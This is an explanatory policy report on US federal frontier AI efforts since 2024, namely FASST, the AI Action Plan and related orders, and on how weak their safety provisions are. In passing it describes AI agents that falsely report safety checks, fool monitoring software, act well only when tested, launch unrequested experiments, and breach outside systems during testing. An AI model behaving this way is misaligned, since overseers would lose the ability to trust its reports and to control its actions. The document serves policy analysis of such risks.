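# US government-directed frontier AI programs since 2024 and their safety provisions

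## What is a government-directed frontier AI effort, and what counts as a safety provision?

Private companies build the most advanced AI systems in the United States. For years the federal government mainly bought from them, funded research and occasionally made rules. Since 2024 it has proposed or begun several efforts to direct part of the work itself. In 2024 the Department of Energy (DOE) proposed a program called FASST (Frontiers in AI for Science, Security and Technology). In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, with tasks for the Pentagon and the national laboratories among many others. In November 2025 President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a national AI-for-science program led by DOE. In June 2026 he signed an executive order on the cyber capabilities of advanced models and, three days later, a memorandum (NSPM-11) on AI in the military and intelligence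 agencies.

An effort counts as government-directed when a federal agency sets the goals and commits public money, staff or computers to them, even if companies do most of the work. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open research questions, lists three ways the US government could set up a national AI project: nationalize AI developers, create its own project, or form a partnership with private firms. None of the measures above nationalizes a company. The United States has tried partnerships, or agency projects that rely heavily on partners.

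### The basic terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the leading edge of capability. A program that only predicts protein shapes is not a frontier model, even if it is the best of its kind. One example of a frontier model is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which showed a marked ability to find and exploit software flaws in April 2026. According to Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026), an analysis of US policy, that ability became an important case in Washington's discussions of cyber risk before the June executive order.

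An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Testers might give a model a copy of a real program, ask it to find a security flaw and write code to exploit it, and count its successes with the safeguards on and then off. The result is a measurement, and someone still has to decide what score is too high and what to do about it.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that AI companies disclosed new incidents that month in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) breached outside systems, including government websites, during testing. An unintended breach counts as loss of control only if the operators also cannot reliably stop the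 agent or correct its behavior.

Independent oversight is review by a body that does not run the program and does not answer to those who do. A federal court is the clearest example. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed "any lawful use" of its models, and a court issued an injunction against the designation. An Energy Department office that checks an Energy Department model is not independent in this sense.

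### Building, buying and testing

A government can build AI models, buy them or test them, and its control over their risks depends on its role. A builder chooses the training data and computing power and can stop the training run. A buyer gets a finished product but can write conditions into the contract, such as who may alter the model or switch it off. A tester learns what a model can do but usually needs someone else's authority to act on the findings.

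FASST would have made DOE mainly a builder of AI, and also a tester. Under the Genesis Mission, DOE is also a builder. Its laboratories are to train scientific models and create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year's cohort. ("Super Intelligence" has been the administration's official name for all AI since September 2026 and does not denote a level of capability.) The Action Plan includes recommendations for the government as builder, buyer and tester. NSPM-11 treats the government mostly as a buyer and instructs it to bring in advanced models from several vendors quickly. The June 2 executive order makes the government a tester, but only of models that companies volunteer.

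The roles can conflict. An agency that badly wants to buy a model has a reason to hope it passes the test.

### The agencies

DOE owns 17 national laboratories and many of the government's largest computers. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's background paper for a hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), lists three of these computers among the world's fastest: Frontier at Oak Ridge, Aurora at Argonne and El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore. Staff at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE responsible for nuclear weapons, have the classified knowledge needed to judge whether a model's answers would help someone make such a weapon.

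The Pentagon, called the Department of War in 2026 documents, buys AI for the armed forces and writes the military's rules on autonomous weapons.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the main civilian tester. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025. According to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee, the tasks Lutnick assigned to CAISI include unclassified evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical weapons risks, evaluations of American and adversary systems, and voluntary agreements with AI companies.

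### How much force each text has

The same safety clause can be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on the kind of text it stands in.

A bill has no legal force unless it becomes law, and it expires at the end of the two-year Congress in which it was introduced, even if a committee has approved it. In 2024 the House Science Committee passed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have authorized a center much like CAISI by law. Without such a law, the commerce secretary largely decides CAISI's duties. Lau and colleagues reported that in September 2026 Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

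A recommendation in a White House plan describes what the president's staff want agencies to do. Officials can legally ignore it, though those who owe their jobs to the president have other reasons to comply. Some recommendations lead to funding. For example, after the Action Plan proposed investment in automated laboratories, the National Science Foundation opened a program of up to $100 million for them.

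Executive orders bind executive branch agencies, within limits. A president cannot use one to override a statute or spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and most orders end with a clause to that effect and another that gives outsiders no right to enforce the order in court. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Boost Science through AI*, noted, for example, that the order behind the Genesis Mission committed no funding to it. Orders are also easy to undo. Trump revoked President Biden's main AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

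Presidential memoranda work similarly. National security memoranda often have classified parts, which makes it harder for outsiders to know what agencies must do. NSPM-11, for example, provides for a classified annex. It replaced NSM-25, a Biden memorandum that had lasted less than twenty months.

A statute binds the president and the agencies until Congress changes it or a court strikes it down, but it does not necessarily put a duty on AI developers. For example, the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 required NIST to write a framework for managing AI risks, but companies do not have to follow it.

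Contracts fall outside this ranking, but they can bind a company more tightly than an order addressed to agencies. NSPM-11 directs the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to secure terms that prevent a vendor from disabling or materially changing a system without the government's knowledge and approval. A voluntary accord, such as the one AI executives signed with Trump in September 2026, has no comparable force by itself.

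### Four questions for a safety provision

A safety provision is a clause directing someone to test for, reduce, report or stop a danger from an AI system. Many clauses that sound like safety provisions require very little. To find out how much a clause requires, it helps to ask who must act, which systems it covers, what triggers the duty, and what follows from a bad result.

The June 2 executive order lets developers hand "covered frontier models" to the government early, but does not oblige them to. Officials then have at most 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. Covered models are those whose cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, so a model that was dangerous only as an aid to making a biological weapon would not qualify. Fudan University links the short, voluntary window to a wish among officials such as David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI,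 to keep safety reviews from becoming a requirement for approval before release. Because the scheme is voluntary, officials who learned of a worrying test result could try to persuade the company but could not veto the release.

The Action Plan's recommendation on AI control (research into keeping AI systems under human control) is weaker on these questions. The White House recommended that CAISI, the National Science Foundation and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, prioritize this research. The recommendation specifies who should act, but not which systems anyone must check, what triggers a check or what consequence follows. The research may well be useful, but a program manager could follow the recommendation fully without ever testing their own agency's models.

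### The 2024 proposal for an AGI program

The boldest proposal for a government effort came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a legislative-branch body that Congress created in 2000 to report each year on the security implications of trade with China. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and acquire it. All twelve members voted for the report.

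The Commission described AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", and added that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These are different standards, because a system could match human capabilities in every domain without surpassing the best people in any of them. The Commission asked Congress in particular for broad authority and funding for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also asked for a "DX rating" for items in the AI supply chain, which is the top priority under the Pentagon's allocation system and obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

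The recommendation contains no safety provisions to which the four questions could be applied. It has no evaluation, no condition for slowing or stopping, and no outside reviewer. Axios (2025) asked Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, about the worry over loss of control. Kuiken answered that most people would rather see the US government than China's hold such a capability, and conceded that "there are definitely risks along the way". His answer addressed who should have AGI rather than whether anybody could control it.

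The Commission can only advise, and its proposal was not adopted. In February 2025 commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials while Congress was busy with its budget bill. The Genesis Mission was the federal program that came closest in rhetoric. Energy Secretary Chris Wright likened it to the Manhattan Project, but DOE's stated aim, as McKenzie reported, is to make American scientists and engineers twice as productive, and to double the impact of their work, within ten years. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025) had no separate chapter on AI. Its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), issued when Kuiken was vice chair, had a chapter on China's bid to control AI production from chips to finished models.

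The main objection to the proposal is that it would provoke the rival it was meant to beat. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued this in 2025, describing a doctrine they called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, if one state makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by striking its data centers. A publicly declared race to AGI, with priority ratings for the hardware, is about as visible a bid as a government could make. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises the related concern that other states would fear a single nation's project as a weapon against them, and proposes a US-led project with allied democracies instead.

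Defenders of the race reply that China is advancing anyway. Kuiken told Axios that the United States should assume it will be surprised by how advanced China is. If that is right, holding back would not protect the United States from a Chinese AGI, but that doesn't show that an American project would escape sabotage. Other critics object to the deterrence doctrine itself. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organization, called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive." The doctrine's defenders answered in AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the coercive act is the bid for total dominance, and that the threat is a form of self-defense. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which also opposes the race, doubts that deterrence could do more than slow AI down. It also warns that if developers harden their projects against cyberattack and other sabotage,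 missiles would be the only threat left.

The risk of theft is a better argument for some government role. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The same paper warns that a central project run without enough caution or security could damage national security more than leaving things as they are. Much then depends on whether a rival can tell help with security from a race for dominance, which the Commission had made harder by announcing the race as the goal.

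### Timeline, 2024 to December 2026

- July 2024: DOE sets out its FASST proposal, and senators introduce a bill to authorize it, which never passes.
- October 2024: President Biden issues NSM-25, a national security memorandum on AI.
- November 19, 2024: The US-China Commission recommends a program to reach AGI.
- January 20, 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.
- January 23, 2025: Trump signs an order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI.
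- June 2025: Lutnick turns the AI Safety Institute into CAISI.
- July 23, 2025: The White House publishes the AI Action Plan.
- November 24, 2025: Trump creates the Genesis Mission by Executive Order 14363.
- May 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with eight AI firms to use their systems on classified networks.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs the executive order on voluntary testing of covered frontier models.
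- June 5, 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11, which replaces NSM-25.
- September 29, 2026: AI executives sign a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with Trump.
- October 8, 2026: DOE announces 18 more Genesis Mission projects, completing the first-year cohort.
- December 3, 2026: The White House says six companies that joined the accord will hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reports.

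## What was FASST, and what safety duties did its bill contain?

FASST was the Department of Energy's (DOE) plan to build large AI models for science, energy and national security at its laboratories. Deputy Energy Secretary David Turk announced it at an exhibition in Washington in May 2024, and DOE released a roadmap on July 16 (*DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence in Science, Security*, 2024). Six days earlier, Senators Joe Manchin of West Virginia and Lisa Murkowski of Alaska had introduced a bill, S. 4664, to write the program into law. Among the dangers for DOE to classify, the bill listed AI systems that deceive their operators and systems that act on their own against human intentions, but it included no instructions for what DOE should do if it found such a system.

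### DOE's case for its own models

Rick Stevens made the case for FASST in *Frontier AI for Science Security and Technology*, a set of slides from Argonne National Laboratory in May 2024. He acknowledged that American companies led the world in commercial AI, but argued that the government was underinvesting in frontier AI that was neither commercial nor military, and had concentrated on reducing AI's risks when it should have been exploiting an advantage. Companies would not fill the gap because much of DOE's work, such as maintaining the nuclear stockpile, has no commercial market.

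Manchin preferred to argue for FASST by pointing to competition with China. At a hearing on September 12, 2024, he showed a chart in which China had 37 percent of high-quality AI research papers and the United States had 13 percent (Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources, *The Department of Energy's Lead Role in Conducting Advanced Computing Research*, 2025). The chart was weak evidence for the bill. Divyansh Kaushik, a policy analyst who favored a large role for the laboratories, testified at the same hearing that paper counts measure basic research and that American companies were "undisputedly in the lead" in frontier models.

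DOE's data was a better argument for FASST. Helena Fu, who ran DOE's Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies, told the committee that commercial language models learn from what people have written on the internet. FASST models would learn from scientific measurements whose origin DOE knew, which matters if a model is to help run a power grid. DOE produces more scientific data than anyone else, some of it classified, and few others could lawfully train a model on the classified part. Kaushik warned in Axios' *DOE aims to move "FASST" on AI with sweeping new initiative* that a frontier model trained on classified data could give an adversary a single point of attack for extracting the secrets.

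Stevens also argued that a government that wants to regulate AI needs experts who do not depend on the companies it regulates, and he proposed DOE as a "trusted neutral party". DOE would have been independent of OpenAI or Google, but it would also have been training about ten large models a year on a fixed schedule, and it could hardly have been neutral about those. Stevens put his slides on AI risk at the end, under the heading "Risk Discussion Backup". They covered disinformation, surveillance, new weapons and faster cyberwarfare. They did not list loss of control as a risk, though "alignment with human values" was among the goals for trustworthy AI.

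### Data, computing, models and applications

DOE divided FASST into four parts. The first was to turn the laboratories' data into a form that a model can learn from. Shaun Gleason of Oak Ridge National Laboratory told the senators that people underestimate this job, because somebody has to organize the data and often label it. Stevens wanted 1,000 trillion tokens (the small units of text or data that a model reads) within five years. By his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4 had learned from about 15 trillion.

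The second part was computing, which Stevens planned to increase from 20 exaflops for AI in fiscal 2026 to 1,000 in 2030. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. The third part was the models, three in the first year and twelve by 2030, each for a field such as biology, materials or nuclear security. The fourth was applications, which were to grow from 10 to 60 over the same years.

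Most of these would not have been general-purpose frontier models. Fu told Axios that FASST was less about chatbots than about models with "the language of biology or chemistry or physics". One item on Stevens's list, a "knowledge integration" model, comes closer. It would have read the scientific literature, proposed hypotheses, talked with people and managed the other models.

The part of FASST with safety in its title was the third part, which was for building models. DOE's full name for it was "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI Models and Systems". DOE expected that by training models at scale, its researchers would learn to predict and manage behavior that appears only in large systems. This reasoning has some merit, since a developer can study the training data and the inside of a model in ways that an outside tester often cannot. But the researchers may not learn this, and DOE's expectation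 doesn't require anyone to act on what they do learn.

### What the bill told DOE to build

The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) contains both versions of S. 4664: the July text, marked for deletion, and the text the Senate energy committee reported in November. Both gave the energy secretary 180 days from enactment to set up FASST and three years to develop "best-in-class" foundation models. Other sections covered energy project permits, grid connections and the power needs of data centers.

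Manchin and Murkowski defined frontier AI as the unexplored leading edge of AI research, including models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. That wording alone covers no existing model, because none can be more capable than the most advanced one. A further clause therefore covered every model with more than one trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers learned in training. Oak Ridge had already worked with the chipmaker AMD and Microsoft on software to train a model of that size on its Frontier supercomputer.

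A parameter count is a crude measure of ability. Stevens put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters, which would have exceeded the bill's one-trillion threshold. Meta's Llama 3, at about 400 billion, would have fallen below it, though he noted that the model was close to OpenAI's newer GPT-4o in ability. Fu conceded that the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which counted the computing used in training, had the same weakness, telling the committee, "It's imperfect." In S. 4664 this would have mattered little, because crossing the threshold triggered no duty. The term "frontier AI" appears in the clauses on what DOE should research and build, and the risk program applied to AI systems of any size.

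Under the bill's definition, a foundation model had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or be easy to modify so that it would. Another clause ordered the energy secretary to develop such models. Read literally, the bill would have directed DOE to build models with dangerous capabilities, and no clause required DOE to test them before using them.

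The bill defined "alignment" as a field of AI safety research that aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. Outside the definitions, the word appears once, in a provision that required the secretary to "establish crosscutting research efforts" within three years on AI risks, reliability, safety, trustworthiness and alignment. The November text added cybersecurity to the list. An alignment researcher at a national laboratory could have cited this provision to ask for money, but it did not require the secretary to apply the research to DOE's own models.

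The largest new structure was a set of at least eight AI research centers. National laboratories would compete to host them, and each center would have a director from the laboratory's staff, a research goal and a plan to reach it within seven years. In November the senators added that at least one center should, as far as practicable, focus on applied energy, but they did not reserve any for risk.

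### The risk program and its list

The main safety clause created an AI Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Program. The energy secretary, in consultation with the secretaries of homeland security, defense and commerce, the director of national intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency, had to run a "comprehensive program to evaluate and mitigate" the safety and security risks of AI systems. As part of it the secretary had to draw up a taxonomy, an ordered list of risks relevant to DOE's missions. In the July version it had to cover at least seven abilities of AI:

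1. to generate information at a given level of classification;
2. to help generate nuclear weapons information;
3. to help generate chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or threats to critical infrastructure and energy security;
4. to help generate malware and other cyber threats serious enough to endanger national security;
5. to undermine public trust in AI or in national security;
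6. to deceive a human operator or a computer system, or otherwise act against the goals of an operator or of automated systems;
7. to act on its own, with hardly any human involvement, against what people intend.

The November version added AI systems' vulnerability to data compromise by malicious hackers and to any other emerging or unforeseen risk that the secretary identified. The second addition would have let DOE extend the list without going back to Congress.

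The first four abilities concern what a person might do with a model's help. With the sixth and seventh, the danger comes from the system itself and doesn't require a malicious user. Suppose DOE had put an AI agent in charge of an automated chemistry laboratory. If the agent falsely reported that it had run a safety check, that would fall under the sixth, and if it started a series of experiments that nobody had asked for or wanted, that would fall under the seventh. The words "or a computer system" also cover an agent that fools only the monitoring program, which is useful because software does much of the monitoring in practice.

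Neither entry amounts to loss of control, which also requires that the operators cannot reliably correct or stop the system. For example, a chemistry agent that ran unwanted experiments but stopped on command would fit the seventh entry. The bill did not mention systems that resist shutdown, copy themselves elsewhere or disable their monitors, although an official willing to read "act in opposition" broadly could have included some of these behaviors.

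The bill also refers to *abilities*, so a tester following the text would ask whether a model can deceive its operator, not whether it tends to do so without being told to. Many capable models can write a convincing lie on request, so for loss of control the tendency is often more important to test.

The program clearly made the energy secretary responsible but did poorly on the other three questions for a safety provision. Its taxonomy covered AI systems and datasets relevant to DOE's missions. These could have included commercial models as well as DOE's own, but the secretary got no power to demand access to a company's model. No event, such as the start of a training run or a planned release, triggered the duty, and the taxonomy had no deadline of its own. The bill attached no consequence to a bad result.

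The verb "mitigate" left much to the secretary's discretion. The taxonomy was the only product the text specified, so only its absence would have been obvious. A determined secretary could have built a serious testing program, with rules about which models the laboratories might use, but a less interested one could have drawn up the taxonomy, held some workshops and told Congress that the program existed.

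### Tests, limits and outside review in the reported text

At the September hearing, Manchin said the bill would "verify the safety of new large language models", but neither version required that. The closest provision would have required the secretary to develop testbeds, which are facilities for trying out hardware, software and algorithms. The secretary could then have decided which models to test, if any. DOE would also have had to develop "capabilities" that agencies and companies could use to make sure that open scientific models are released responsibly, but using them was optional.

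The rest of the November text does not make up for this, because it gives no official the power to halt a training run or withdraw a model and requires no outside review of the program. Its only numerical limits on models are in the definitions. The energy secretary would have had to report to Congress each year on progress, findings and spending, so DOE would have described its own performance. The bill would also have given Fu's office a basis in statute, with a director appointed by the secretary and a mission that included informing decisions about the risks of new technologies.

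A firmer general duty required the secretary to ensure "robust cybersecurity" in all the AI work under the program, and the November version added data security. This would have helped against theft, a real danger for valuable models, but security does not prevent a model from deceiving the people who run it.

The November text has a new section on visitors to the national laboratories from certain rival countries, and it is more tightly drafted than the bill's AI safety provisions. It defines the visitors covered and makes DOE's head of counterintelligence responsible. If that official had reason to suspect a visitor, he or she would have to advise the laboratory and describe the risk. The laboratory could ignore the advice, but Congress would learn every quarter how many such visitors had access and how often laboratories had acted against the advice. A similar clause for AI would have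 required a warning to the laboratory when a model failed a test, and a report to Congress on how many of those models went into use anyway.

Some testing was already happening without the bill. Fu told the senators that the NNSA had been evaluating both open and proprietary models since before Biden's 2023 order, with data scientists working alongside nuclear and radiological experts. DOE was also negotiating an agreement to share this expertise with the AI Safety Institute. S. 4664 would not have required any of this work to continue.

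### The money

As introduced, the bill authorized $2.4 billion a year for five years, or $12 billion in total. An authorization permits spending, but Congress must provide the money through a later appropriations act. Eight centers at the minimum of $30 million each would have taken $240 million a year, a tenth of the annual amount. At least another tenth had to go to training AI workers. That left roughly $1.9 billion a year for the secretary to divide, and the bill reserved none of it for the risk program.

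The November text dropped these amounts. Manchin and Murkowski offered that text themselves, as an amendment to the Senate bill, so opponents on the committee did not force the cut.

| | Introduced, July 2024 | Reported, November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole program | $2.4 billion a year for five years | No amount |
| Each research center | At least $30 million a year | No amount |
| Workforce training | At least 10 percent of the total | No share |
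| New researchers | At least 500 | At least 500 |
| Risk program | No amount | No amount |
| Vetting laboratory visitors | Not in the bill | "Such sums as may be necessary" |

Congress could still have funded FASST through the yearly budget, but DOE would have had no figure in law to cite. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, still describes a bill with $2.4 billion a year, but that figure was deleted after the July version.

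The president had requested $455 million, less than a fifth of one year's funding in the July bill, while Kaushik thought the program would arguably need tens of billions over five years. Stevens estimated that FASST needed about 2,000 more people, four times the bill's minimum. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, repeated that estimate in its comments to DOE.

DOE's own planning also had no budget item for risk work. *FASST & Related AI Initiatives* (Hoisie, 2025), a set of slides from Brookhaven National Laboratory, splits the same $2.4 billion a year into $1 billion, $700 million, $500 million and $200 million for the program's four parts. The models budget might have covered some safety testing, but that testing would have competed with model training for funds.

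### What DOE asked the public

In September 2024 the Department of Energy (DOE) asked outsiders how to carry out FASST, in a published request for information. One of the sixteen questions was about safety testing. DOE asked what it should consider in its "ongoing AI red-teaming and safety tests", particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. (Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses.) DOE also asked how to weigh the benefits of releasing scientific models openly against the security risks. Under "Governance" it asked about partnerships with industry and civil society. It did not ask who should oversee FASST, or about systems acting against their operators.

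The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security sent the more detailed of the two main replies on safety. Its *Response to DOE RFI on the Frontiers in AI for Science, Security* (Hanke, Hopkins and Cicero, 2024) proposed four steps. First, DOE should define the capabilities that could lead to a pandemic, such as making it much easier to recreate an extinct virus. Second, before evaluating any model, it should set measurable risk thresholds and decide what would follow if a model crossed one. Third, it should evaluate models before release. Finally, it should apply safeguards in proportion to the results, from screening users to stopping the model's development.

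The order of the steps matters because an agency that picks its threshold after seeing the score can always pick one that its model passes. These steps would have given S. 4664 the trigger and the consequence it lacked, at least for biology. Hanke and colleagues thought the method would also work for chemical and nuclear risks. It is harder to see how it would work for deception, since a model might behave well because it is being tested.

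They also warned that testing itself could be dangerous. A detailed evaluation of a biological model could guide an attacker, so they recommended that DOE keep the specifics secret. They said its scientists should not make a dangerous pathogen to find out whether a model's design works, and could test a comparable change in a harmless one. Testers should also consider what a model could do in combination with other models and automated laboratories, which was relevant to FASST because the program planned to build all of these.

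Hanke and colleagues wanted most biological data to stay public. They would have restricted a narrow class, such as data on how dangerous pathogens spread or evade immunity, to researchers with a legitimate need. They said DOE should normally not use its resources to support models likely to create pandemic-level risks, and should never publish such a model even if a formal review allowed it. They cited Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released. Somebody made a version without the safeguards, and it gave information about biological weapons much more readily. A developer cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

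The other reply, the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology (FASST) Initiative* (2024), covered a wider range of risks. The Center, an advocacy group in Washington, asked DOE to test for misuse and for "technical risks" that arise without any malicious actor, such as loss of control. It also wanted DOE to design its tests with the AI Safety Institute and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and to use the results to decide how much of a model to release and how strictly to check users' identities.

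Outside help with test design offers some protection against lenient self-assessment, but under both proposals DOE would still have judged its own models. Hanke and colleagues suggested a forum where government, companies and independent experts could share information about risks, some of it classified. The forum would have had no authority over FASST.

### How FASST ended

The Senate energy committee approved the November text on November 19, 2024, according to the American Institute of Physics' bill-tracker page *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024). Two days later Manchin reported it to the full Senate without a written report, so the committee left no formal explanation of why the funding was no longer in the bill. FastDemocracy's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) lists the bill's placement on the Senate calendar that day as its last action. The full Senate never voted on it, and the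 bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

FASST never became a funded program. In December 2024, the Department of Energy's *Notice of Request for Information (RFI) on Frontiers in AI for Science* (2024) still called it a "proposed initiative" and reopened the comment period until February 17, 2025, citing "overwhelming public interest". In his slides of January 23, after a new administration had taken office, Hoisie replaced the four yearly sums with question marks and sketched a "FASST 2.0". Laboratory scientists would get first-class access to leading AI models, and DOE would measure how well commercial systems handled its hardest problems. The sketch included nothing on the risks of the models themselves. It also shifted DOE somewhat from building AI toward using what companies had built. OpenAI was to supply the model for a first trial session with scientists that February.

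Lockwood's online notes on FASST record that the Genesis Mission replaced it. The new program took up the laboratories' data, the supercomputers and the scientific models. The Department of Energy's *Request for Information (RFI) on Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025) revived the idea of partnerships, and later bills in Congress revived the proposal that the department should evaluate advanced AI.

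## What does the AI Action Plan ask of the Pentagon and the national laboratories?

FASST would have put DOE's AI work into one program with its own budget. The Trump White House released *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) on July 23, six months after the FASST bill expired. The plan instead spreads tasks over more than a dozen agencies and provides no money for them. Three officials signed it: David Sacks; Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; and Marco Rubio, as national security adviser. Their stated goal was American dominance in AI.

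Each part of the plan has a short rationale and a list of recommended actions, most of which name an agency to lead or participate. None of the defense, laboratory or safety items has a deadline. The closest thing to a schedule is a recommendation that CAISI hold meetings on AI evaluation at least twice a year.

### The Pentagon's tasks

The AI Action Plan says the armed forces must "aggressively adopt AI" while keeping its use secure and reliable, and most of its items for the Pentagon are about adoption. One item that could also serve safety says the Pentagon should establish an AI & Autonomous Systems Virtual Proving Ground, beginning with a study of the technical, geographic, security and resource requirements. Armies use proving grounds to test weapons before issuing them to troops. A virtual one could do some of this testing in simulation, for example by running a drone swarm's software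 through thousands of mock engagements. The plan does not specify which systems must be tested there or what would happen if one failed, so the Pentagon could build the facility and still field a system that had not been tested there.

The Action Plan also recommends that the Pentagon list the workflows it most wants to automate with AI, in both operations and support. Once it has automated one successfully, it "should strive to permanently transition" to the AI version as quickly as practicable. This is sensible because large organizations often buy new software and keep paying people to do the job the old way. But if the Pentagon hands the routing of spare parts to an AI agent and reassigns the clerks, and an update a year later makes the agent misroute parts, few people will be left who know how to do the work by hand. That would weaken the Pentagon's control over the agent, since control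 includes being able to take a task back. The plan doesn't define "successfully", and it recommends neither a trial period with people working in parallel nor a way to return to the old process.

The Action Plan recommends that the Pentagon sign contracts with cloud companies and other operators of computing infrastructure for priority access to their machines in a national emergency. The contracts are meant to let the military make full use of AI in "a significant conflict". The US-China Commission had wanted similar priority for its proposed AGI program.

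The White House expected agencies to use AI on some of the government's most sensitive data, so it wanted data centers that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". The plan asks the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, the National Security Council and NIST, including CAISI, to write technical standards for these centers with industry. Bill Anderson-Samways of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, welcomed the idea and said the administration should require contractors to use such centers to train and fine-tune military models as well as to run them, because a foreign state could attack a model during training or fine-tuning too.

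Under the AI Action Plan, the Pentagon should work with NIST and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to "continue to refine" its existing frameworks, roadmaps and toolkits on responsible AI and generative AI. Refining them could mean tightening or loosening them, so almost any revision would satisfy this item. ODNI got the more definite job of publishing a standard for the intelligence agencies on AI assurance (evidence that a system works as it should).

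### The laboratories' tasks

DOE leads only one item alone, an expansion of research training for students and educators at its laboratories. It shares the others, mostly with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and NIST, and none of them directs DOE to train its own large models, which had been the main part of FASST.

The White House wanted DOE, NSF, NIST and others to invest in automated laboratories, where robots carry out experiments that a scientist or a program orders remotely. The laboratories would serve fields from materials science to neuroscience. The White House reasoned that AI predictions are of little use unless scientists can also run many more experiments. Companies, agencies or research institutions could build the laboratories in coordination with the national laboratories. The plan's item on these laboratories includes no rule on which experiments an AI system may start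 by itself.

The nearest safeguard is in the plan's biosecurity section, which recommends requiring institutions that receive federal research money to order synthetic DNA and similar molecules only from suppliers that screen the sequences and verify their customers. The White House asked for this requirement to be enforced "rather than relying on voluntary attestation". It recommended nothing as firm for the safety of AI models themselves.

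DOE and NSF should also set up secure computing environments where researchers can use AI on restricted federal data under controlled access. Controlling access to the data does not determine who can later query a model trained on it, so an adversary might still extract secrets from the model, a danger Kaushik had raised about FASST.

The plan recommends that DOE support AI evaluation in two ways. With NSF, it should invest in testbeds where researchers try out AI systems in secure, real-world settings, in fields such as agriculture, transportation and health care. The White House wanted the testbeds to help bring new systems to market, so they are for developing products as much as for finding dangers. With NIST, NSF and other science agencies, DOE should also support "the science of measuring and evaluating AI models", which includes research on whether tests measure what their designers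 think they measure. That research could improve every other evaluation in the plan, though this recommendation does not require DOE to evaluate anything.

### The case for research on AI control

The White House wrote that the inner workings of frontier AI systems are "poorly understood" and that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. This makes the systems hard to predict, and therefore hard to use in defense or other settings where "lives are at stake". Research breakthroughs could allow the United States to use AI to its fullest potential in national security. Breaking Defense, a trade publication, remarked that generative AI is arguably hard to trust even when the stakes are lower, and pointed to a warning in a Marine Corps field manual.

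This argument is about usefulness, and it gives officials who care mainly about military advantage a reason to fund safety research. But it does not commit them to holding back a system until they can predict its behavior, so a commander who needs the system urgently could accept the whole argument and still use the system.

The plan recommends three actions. DARPA should work with CAISI and NSF to lead a technology program on interpretability (understanding why a model does what it does), AI control and adversarial robustness (holding up under deliberate attack). The next national strategy for AI research should prioritize the same subjects. The Pentagon, DOE, CAISI, the Department of Homeland Security, NSF and academic partners should also organize a hackathon in which the best people from American universities test AI systems for "transparency, effectiveness, use control, and security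 vulnerabilities". Few other items in the plan would bring in testers from outside the government. However, the plan does not recommend publishing the hackathon's results or fixing the problems the testers find.

### Evaluating frontier models and responding to incidents

The plan's recommendations on testing frontier models for dangerous abilities are in its chapter on diplomacy and security, after those on export controls. The White House wrote that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive (CBRNE) weapons, and may create new security vulnerabilities. It added that because American models lead the field, their dangers are probably "a preview" of what foreign adversaries will soon have. By this reasoning, testing an American model is partly a way to gather intelligence about future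 foreign ones, even if nobody changes the American model afterward.

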